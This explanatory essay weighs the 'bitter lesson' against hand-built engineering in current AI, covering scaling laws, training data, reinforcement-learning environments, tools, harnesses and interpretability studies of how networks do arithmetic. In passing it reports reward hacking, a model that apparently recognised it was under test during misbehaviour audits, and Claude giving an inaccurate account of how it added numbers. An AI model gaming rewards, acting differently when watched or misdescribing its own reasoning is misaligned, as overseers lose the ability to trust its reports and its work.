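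A useful way to reconcile the two, suggested by a commenter on Brooks's post, is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not right ones. Convolution and the rules of chess mostly do this, but a handwritten list of what makes a chess position good will exclude some good positions its authors never imagined.

### Which cases count

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. All four have a clear measure of success, and either a simulator that takes little compute to run or a large amount of recorded data. He chose prominent examples rather than a random sample, and his list omits the general methods that failed. One was the General Problem Solver, a general search program that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began in 1957, which solved logic puzzles but little else.

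Lenat's early program AM searched for interesting mathematics, starting with 115 concepts and about 250 heuristics. It rediscovered prime numbers, then ran out of concepts that its heuristics rated as interesting. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new heuristics. With Lenat's help, it designed a fleet of 96 mostly slow, heavily armoured ships that won a national war-game tournament in 1981, but it too eventually stopped producing new ideas. These two failures of general search led Lenat to build Cyc by hand.

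Sutton could reply that these programs had hardly any compute. EURISKO used about 1,300 hours on a machine far slower than a modern phone. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the lesson hard to test. If a general method fails, it may only need more compute, and if a hand-built system succeeds, a general method may still overtake it later. Without a time limit, no result could count against the lesson. A hand-built system that outperforms general methods for ten years may well be the right choice for someone deciding what to build this year.

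Built-in structure still has a clear advantage when people already have an exact method. A navigation program finds the shortest route with an algorithm descended from one that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. The algorithm gives the right answer for any map, and training a network to guess the route would be slower and less reliable. The advantage is also clear when data are scarce or hard to produce. Chemists use neural networks to predict the forces between atoms, and each training example can take hours of quantum-mechanical calculation. In 2022 researchers reported that a network with the symmetries of space built in, so that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces with it, could match other networks with up to 1,000 times fewer examples.

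Weather forecasting mixes the two approaches. Since 2023, trained networks have beaten conventional simulations on many measures of accuracy, and they run in minutes. The forecasting programs no longer contain the equations of physics, but most were trained almost entirely on a reconstruction of past weather that scientists made by combining observations with a physics-based simulation.

### Sutton's doubt about language models

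Sutton was not sure that the success of language models confirmed the bitter lesson, though many people considered it the best confirmation. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he agreed that language models use massive computation but said they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relies on human knowledge and is eventually surpassed. He also objected that predicting the next word is not a goal in the outside world, and that a model that learns what people would say gets no feedback from the world on whether it was right.

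Whether language models are an example of Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" depends on which part of the lesson matters. If the point is to save people from building a separate system for each task, they are an excellent example, because a model trained on text that people wrote for other purposes can do thousands of tasks. But "The Bitter Lesson" also recommends agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered." By that standard, pretraining looks more like the hand-built knowledge base Cyc, because it fills the system with things people have already discovered.

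Go is the best precedent for Sutton's prediction. AlphaGo learned from human games and beat the champion, and AlphaGo Zero then did better without them. AlphaProof partly followed this approach, as most of its training came from its own attempts at proofs. Developers now also train general models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so these models no longer learn only by imitating text.

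But AlphaProof and the general models began with a network pretrained on human writing, and nobody has yet built a system of comparable breadth without such pretraining. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go determine who has won. A system learning law or nursing entirely from its own experience would need some measure of how well it had done, and for most such work people would have to provide it.

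## How much of a present-day AI system comes from one method

A product such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both released in late 2026, combines one very large pretrained network with further rounds of training, a set of tools and a good deal of ordinary software. As part of the further training, developers pay professionals to write tests of good work in law, medicine and many other fields, and train their models against those tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), concedes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that from afar this looks like a different technique for each capability. He argues that most of the techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Whether he is right depends on how much each addition contributes and how much separate human work it takes.

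### One loss for every subject

Pretraining improves a network on a single score, its average loss in predicting the next token, which laboratories call the pretraining loss or log-perplexity. OpenAI measures it on a sample of its own code held out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the network typically gives the correct token a probability of *e*^(−0.99), or 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

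A small difference in average loss can separate models of very unequal ability, because most tokens are easy and improvement on the hard ones barely changes the average. Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens includes ten digits that a reader could get only by adding up some numbers. A network that can't add gives each correct digit a probability of one in ten, for a loss of 2.3 per digit. If it learns to add, those losses fall almost to zero, but the average for the page falls by only 0.023. The same page may contain a quotation in French, a closing bracket and the outcome of a lawsuit. Predicting each takes a different skill, and nobody has to score the skills separately. Learning grammar and common facts lowers the loss most at first. After that, further improvement has to come from harder things.

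Pachocki calls the network a compressor because prediction and compression are equivalent. A program can store a token in about one bit if the network gave it a probability of 1/2, and in ten bits if the probability was 1/1,024, so a lower loss means a smaller file. This equivalence also connects pretraining to Solomonoff's universal predictor.

How far the loss falls is fairly predictable. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

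*L* = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large network with unlimited data, because the next word can't be predicted perfectly. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations.

| Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 1.94 |
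| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 |

The top row shows Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann's team built to test the law. Using a hundred times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.12, which makes the correct continuation of a 100-token passage about 200,000 times as probable. The next hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.06. Other researchers have since corrected the constants, which would also differ with each laboratory's data, but the law's general shape has held up.

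The formula has no term for chess or French, as a neat would hope. However, it predicts only the average, and developers had to train the models to find out which skills they would have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss in OpenAI's models.

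### Choosing the data

In 2019 a standard open collection of training text held about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 open collections drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers filtered the pages with a classifier, a small model trained to predict which pages would improve a language model.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the gains from better data with those from better model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a published collection of text. They trained models using many combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest compute budget, 10¹⁹ operations, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and six years of improvements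 in model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new design didn't need a particular collection of text to work.

Patel and Han warn that these were tiny models. A small network has limited capacity, so its training data must be chosen carefully, while a large one may do better with nearly all the data available. They also point out that better design helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models can't detect.

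Filtering mostly extends the one method, because the loss stays the same and one classifier can sort pages on every subject. But developers also make choices by subject, such as how much computer code to put in the mixture. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes this as fairly boring work that may still bring gains. When a team sees its model fail at tax law and looks for tax documents, it is doing separate work on tax.

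The content of the data may matter more than anything else in pretraining. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI researcher who had trained many models and found that, given the same data and enough training, nearly all of them ended up at the same point, whatever their design. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) argues from the link between loss and compression that if a model has a low training loss and also does well on a benchmark, the benchmark is probably statistically close to the training data. A high score is then weaker evidence of ability on unfamiliar tasks than it seems. This is a fair warning about multiple-choice tests, but it applies less to the mathematics of October 2026, since no collection of text contained the answers, although existing text may well have contained most of the techniques.

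### Examples and human judgements

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Given the question "How do I descale a kettle?", it may add three more questions, as a page of household queries might. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, using the same next-token loss as before. They then collect judgements. A person compares two answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

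probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Further training adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, is the best-documented case. About 40 contractors wrote the examples and made the comparisons. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the compute used for pretraining. The model also followed instructions in other languages, though the contractors' material was nearly all in English. The way of answering it learned from the contractors carried over to subjects they had not covered, which is what a neat would want from the human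 work.

If pretraining supplies most of the ability, a better pretrained network should also get more out of the same post-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that something like this happens with good behaviour. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the figures for four Claude models that entered post-training together. In automated audits for misbehaviour, where a lower score is better, the smallest scored 3.19 and the larger ones 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. Kaplan is right to call the evidence preliminary, because the model with the best score also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested.

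### Tasks made for training

Reinforcement learning needs more preparation. Someone has to build an environment, which consists of a task, the files and tools for doing it, and a program or another model that scores the result. In a typical coding environment, the task is to repair a program that fails a test. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two of them pass. If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to how far each was from the average:

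change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × gradient of the log-probability of the attempt

Each successful attempt counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Training still adjusts the same weights step by step, and nobody has to write down how to repair the program.

The effect on ability has been large. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Both 机器之心 and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, report them from Kaplan's article. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so figures in the loss column can be compared only between models from the same company.

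| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They gained 15.5 and 22 points respectively over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but gained only 10 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the jump from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz goes further and reads OpenAI's chart as showing that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

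That may give the purpose-built tasks too much credit, because other things changed in the same months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, let models reason at length, and spend more compute on each answer. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a broader estimate, based on 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a whole improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress came from something other than a lower loss. The uncertainty range for that share is 35% to 75%, and the leading closed models may differ.

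It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning teaches a model and how much it brings out abilities the model already has. Raschka thinks pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training helps the model access it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go starting from random weights, shows that trial and error can also teach new abilities, but nobody trains a general model from random weights on office tasks alone.

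机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments. Somebody has to check each one, because a careless reward can do damage: intense training magnifies whatever behaviour is rewarded, including tricks that raise the score without doing the job. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, five times what Yuxi Liu estimates Cyc cost in four decades. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and mark tasks for AI laboratories, said in late 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day.

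To some people in the field, this looks like a form of hand-building. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has compared it to the era of expert systems, when companies paid experts to turn their thinking into rules. Companies now pay experts to produce worked examples that a network can learn from. Dwarkesh Patel, quoting Millidge in a December 2025 essay, added that people don't need a special training phase for every piece of software they might use at work. He argued that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, laboratories would have little reason to train them to use spreadsheets beforehand.

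The defenders can reasonably answer that Cyc's staff had to know what followed from what, whereas someone building an environment only has to recognise success, which is often much easier. A model can also pass a test in a way the test's author never thought of, and the skills it learns may transfer to other tasks. In July 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds environments, compared reinforcement learning to language modelling before GPT-3, when developers still trained a separate version of a model for each task. They predicted that training on a wide enough variety of tasks would make this unnecessary in reinforcement learning too, and guessed that it would take tasks amounting to some 10,000 years of work. They have an obvious interest in selling that many tasks, but their prediction fits the neat position, because they expect each new task to require less work.

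So far the evidence is mixed. The general models that did well at the mathematical olympiad, and the one that later solved problems across many branches of mathematics, had clearly learned more than a list of exercises. But Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures and not on a fourth, built from WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning had not concentrated on work under such restrictions. If training on ordinary coding tasks doesn't carry over to slightly odd ones, that is some support for the scruffies' view.

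Purpose-built tasks are therefore the addition that most resembles hand-building. The training procedure belongs to the one method, but the environments are separate engineering to the extent that each helps only with its own subject. Laboratories could settle much of this question by publishing how many environments it took to train each new skill in successive generations of models.

### Tools and the hybrid claim

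A language model uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. To multiply two twelve-digit numbers, for example, it can write a line of Python. Ordinary software, rather than the network, then runs the line to compute the exact product and puts the result into the model's context window.

Gary Marcus, who had argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic systems, claimed victory in a July 2025 essay. He pointed out that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did much better when they could run code. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields, Grok 4 got about 25% right without tools and 39% with them. A Python interpreter applies explicit rules to symbols, as logic programs do. Marcus concluded that the laboratories had adopted, without admitting it, the hybrid approach they used to dismiss.

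Marcus is right that the systems are hybrids. The usual objection is that nobody built the symbolic part for the tasks it now helps with. People wrote Python as a general tool for their own use, and the model decides when to use it and writes the program. The hybrids Marcus called for in 2020 would have contained a large stock of structured knowledge about the world, whereas today's products get nearly all of their knowledge from training. Tools also don't always explain why one system outperforms another. OpenAI's general model had no tools at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, yet it scored higher than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had a year earlier with Lean and a geometry engine built in.

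If a model could do the same work without Python, only more slowly, its use of Python could be compared to a mathematician's use of a calculator, which doesn't make the mathematician's mind a hybrid. But present networks often can't do long exact calculations on their own, so the interpreter does work that the network has not learned to do. Adding tools is therefore separate engineering, though an interpreter takes relatively little effort because the same one serves physics, accounting and chess. A connection to a particular hospital's records system takes more, because an engineer has to build it for that hospital.

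### The harness

The software that runs the model, called a harness, is also conventional, handwritten code. The simplest harness is a loop that sends the model a goal and a list of tools, carries out the command the model writes, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model signals that the job is finished. A better harness also saves notes when the context window fills up, lets several copies of the model divide the work, and blocks commands that could do damage.

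Results on ARC-AGI-3 give an idea of how much a model's setup can matter. The test is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

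Thirty points is a lot to get from the software around a model. Still, when the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored less than 1%, so most of the rise over those eight months didn't depend on the adapted setup. The purpose of the adaptation also matters. Code that suits one company's models and serves every game is part of the one-time work of developing a method, whereas code that hints at how a particular game works would be separate work on that game. A harness is always engineering from outside the network, but one that helps with thousands of tasks is not a strong objection to the neats' view.

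### A few ideas or many adjustments

Even the neat core took a lot of human work, and researchers disagree about what kind of work it was. Genewein and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves between threefold and sixfold a year. They think most of this gain comes from small changes, and cite a 2023 machine-learning paper by Ding and colleagues in support.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed well-known improvements from small models to measure each one's effect, they could account for a factor of less than 10. Other improvements in the literature added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained. They then compared transformers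 with LSTMs, older networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. When they extrapolated this trend to large models, they could explain a total factor of about 6,900, more than half of which came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm's benefit can grow with scale. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A team that tested it on a small model would hardly notice the gain.

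The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Most changes are small, and a few bring most of the gain once models are large. Patel and Han's results fit this. Their data and design gains multiply to a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year, well short of threefold a year, and all their designs were transformers trained on a small budget. Either account is compatible with the neats' position, because many adjustments to one learning procedure are still work on one procedure, so long as each helps with every subject. Evidence that each adjustment helps with only one subject would count against that position.

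Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Faisal and 机器之心, part of his evidence is that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because the experiments that lead to better algorithms use so much of it.

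In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly, so something else must have changed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for the speed-up as four to ten times. The test data are a small sample of code, and newer models train on more code, which could exaggerate the speed-up. This bias seems minor, since the losses of Ivanov's open models on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together.

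Such a jump could come from many ordinary improvements, held back and then released together with a large increase in compute, rather than from a breakthrough. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests this explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, only that other explanations have to be more convincing.

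Anthropic's figures give gw some support. According to 机器之心, the loss of Anthropic's Claude models fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November. In Anthropic's own units, the loss fell by about 0.025 a year in the first period and 0.043 a year in the second. Anthropic's progress may be speeding up too, but by a factor of less than two, not seven.

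OpenAI's capability scores did not accelerate to match its losses, which one would expect if pretraining accounts for only part of a model's capability. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's scores separately and found that the rate of improvement had increased just once at each, by a factor of about two, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. He suspects that both increases came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the biggest change of pace in recent years came from a single idea, though Anthropic has needed thousands of purpose-built tasks to apply it.

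## What training produces inside a neural network

The rule for training a network is short, but the trained network can be complicated, just as natural selection is a simple process that produced a complicated brain. Training could produce one elegant procedure or thousands of unrelated tricks like those the scruffies expected people to write. Researchers can't tell which from the rule alone, so they have to examine trained networks.

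### How researchers look inside

Networks are much easier to study than brains, because a researcher can record every number in them, change any of those numbers and run the same input again. In the method Anthropic (2025) describes, researchers first identify "features", the building blocks that a model uses in its computations, and then trace the circuits through which they interact. The neuron, one of the simple units that make up the network, is a natural candidate for a building block. Its output for a given input is called its activation.

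Researchers can learn what a neuron responds to by running a large amount of text through the network and collecting the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. They can test whether the neuron affects the output by setting its activation to zero or swapping in its activation from a different input. The same swap works on a whole layer. For example, while a model is completing "226 − 68 =", a researcher can replace one layer's activations with those it had for "21 + 17 =". If the model's answer shifts from 158 towards 38, that layer carries information about the result.

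The second step is necessary because the first can mislead. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard statistics of the time identified parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux's team warns that many tools for studying networks, including some that test cause and effect, can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good study therefore needs a comparison, such as the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

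### A network that adds by turning circles

One early success was *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which showed how a small transformer does addition around a clock face. On an ordinary clock, 8 + 7 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. The researchers used a clock with 113 hours, which makes 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and trained the transformer on fewer than a third of them. It first memorised the training pairs and got the rest wrong. Much later in training, it suddenly began to get the rest right too, a change that researchers call grokking.

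The network had learned to turn each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock with 0 at the top, each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line and so doesn't wrap around to the start as a circle does.

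The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

- cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* × cos *y* − sin *x* × sin *y*
- sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* × cos *y* + cos *x* × sin *y*

For 240° and 210°, the first gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle between *c* and the total. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) writes this score as cos(*ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *ω* is the angle for one hour.

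The right answer always scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which leaves only a small margin. The network therefore repeats the calculation with larger angles per hour and adds up the scores. The table shows the result for 8 + 7 at 30° and at 150° an hour.

| Possible answer | Score at 30° an hour | Score at 150° an hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
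| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

No other answer on the clock scores above 0. The second circle increases the right answer's lead from 0.13 to 1. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the original networks used between three and eight such circles.

Nobody had programmed trigonometry into the network. Nanda's team found that the circles developed gradually while the memorised answers still dominated the output, and that training later removed the memorised answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the change to the training procedure's penalty on large weights. Memorising each extra example requires larger weights, but the trigonometric method needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers.

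Some details are accidental even here. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that each neuron settles on a single frequency (one size of angle per hour), and that the random initial weights determine which one. Different training settings can also produce different mechanisms for the same task, although the 2025 paper on a universal algorithm argues that these mechanisms share one abstract plan.

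Multiplication around a clock face seemed much messier than addition. Analysts who looked for circles found that the network used every frequency, and they suspected a different, less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to how they had described the numbers. On a clock with seven hours, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Because 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 is 12, or 5 on this clock. When researchers relabelled each number by its power, they found that the network was again doing addition around a circle. A network can therefore look scruffy because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms.

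### A bag of heuristics

Arithmetic looked quite different in language models, which learn it as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, the largest with 70 billion weights, without training them further on arithmetic. They used problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough for the model to read each as a single token. By swapping activations between problems, they found which parts of the model did the arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe in most detail, those parts accounted for 96% of its performance. A few attention components copied information about the numbers to the end of the prompt, and neurons in the second half of the network turned it into an answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do this.

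Many of these neurons followed rules that a person could recognise. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when an operand fell within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but several together can. Suppose one rule adds a point to every answer from 150 to 180, another to every answer from 135 to 165, and a third to every answer ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, gets all three points. Nikankin's team called this a "bag of heuristics", neither a proper algorithm nor a memorised table of answers.

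An automatic test sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer. Removing several types that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In one of the models, whose developers had published snapshots from its training, removing 25 well-chosen neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage tested. The rules had built up gradually, with no sign of a tidier method earlier or later in training.

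When the model made mistakes, many rules applied, but together they did not support the right answer strongly enough. The rules don't extend to numbers of any length, as column subtraction does. The researchers acknowledge that they may have imposed human ideas on the network by choosing the categories themselves. They also note that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

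Later work on language models found more order than the word "bag" suggests. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark of MIT reported that three models, two of which Nikankin's team had also studied, represent a number as a point on a spiral. The spiral combines several circles with a straight line for rough size, and the models add partly by rotating around the spiral, much like the small clock network. The two accounts can both be right, because a neuron that is active for every even number follows a wave that repeats every two numbers. It can therefore look like a separate rule or like part of a circle.

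Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the answer was in the nineties, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, which is the method people write about but not the method it had used. Again, the mechanism falls between the single clean algorithm of the clock network and a collection of unrelated rules, since the two paths fit together and the last-digit path works for any pair of numbers with those endings.

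It isn't clear why the clock network came out tidier than the others. It was trained for a long time on a single task, whereas arithmetic is a small part of what a language model learns. A rule that helps with a few sums lowers the language model's loss immediately, whether or not it is part of a good general method.

### Neurons with one main job

For years, the neurons in language models were hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons responded to mixtures of unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in the same neuron. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixtures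 into cleaner features, and studied those features instead of individual neurons.

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped describe the cat-and-car neuron, said in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and Cammarata counts the two sides separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%, although it studied an older model with weaker tools.

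Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron comes to detect more things during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. But what counts as one job is partly a matter of judgement. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and the 90% figure depends on how many weak responses the analyst includes. Cammarata calls the estimate preliminary and warns against treating it as precise.

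Work at Anthropic supports the general picture with a different test. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in an open Llama model is active for both the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. These seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the next word more likely to be "John". They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact.

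*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) then tested short descriptions of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons were still true mixtures. Tigges and Cammarata work for Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting networks, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the results from Anthropic and from Arora's team point to the same conclusion.

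### Clean parts and a complicated whole

Even if nearly every neuron has a clear job, the network as a whole can be too complicated for anyone to follow. Cyc was too complicated to follow, even though people could read each of its millions of assertions.

Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, in the part of the model they tested, raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models and counted the neurons that had to stay on. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, densely connected models,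 by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

At one second per neuron, a person would need ten eight-hour days to look at every neuron the largest Gemma model uses to predict a single token. A list of neurons is not yet an explanation, because much depends on how they affect each other. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits they could see for a prompt of a few dozen words, and those circuits were only part of the computation. AI agents can now do some of this work, as they did for Tigges's team, so it should take people less time, but it is unclear whether people could understand all the resulting explanations.

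Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside its models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that a complete account had proven difficult and that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason for the short timeline is that the newest Claude models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical goals a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) explains. Neel Nanda was the lead author of the clock study, which is still one of the best examples of what full reverse-engineering can achieve.

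These decisions do not contradict Cammarata, since most neurons may well be easy to describe even if a full account of a model is not yet possible.

### Uniform in design, varied in content

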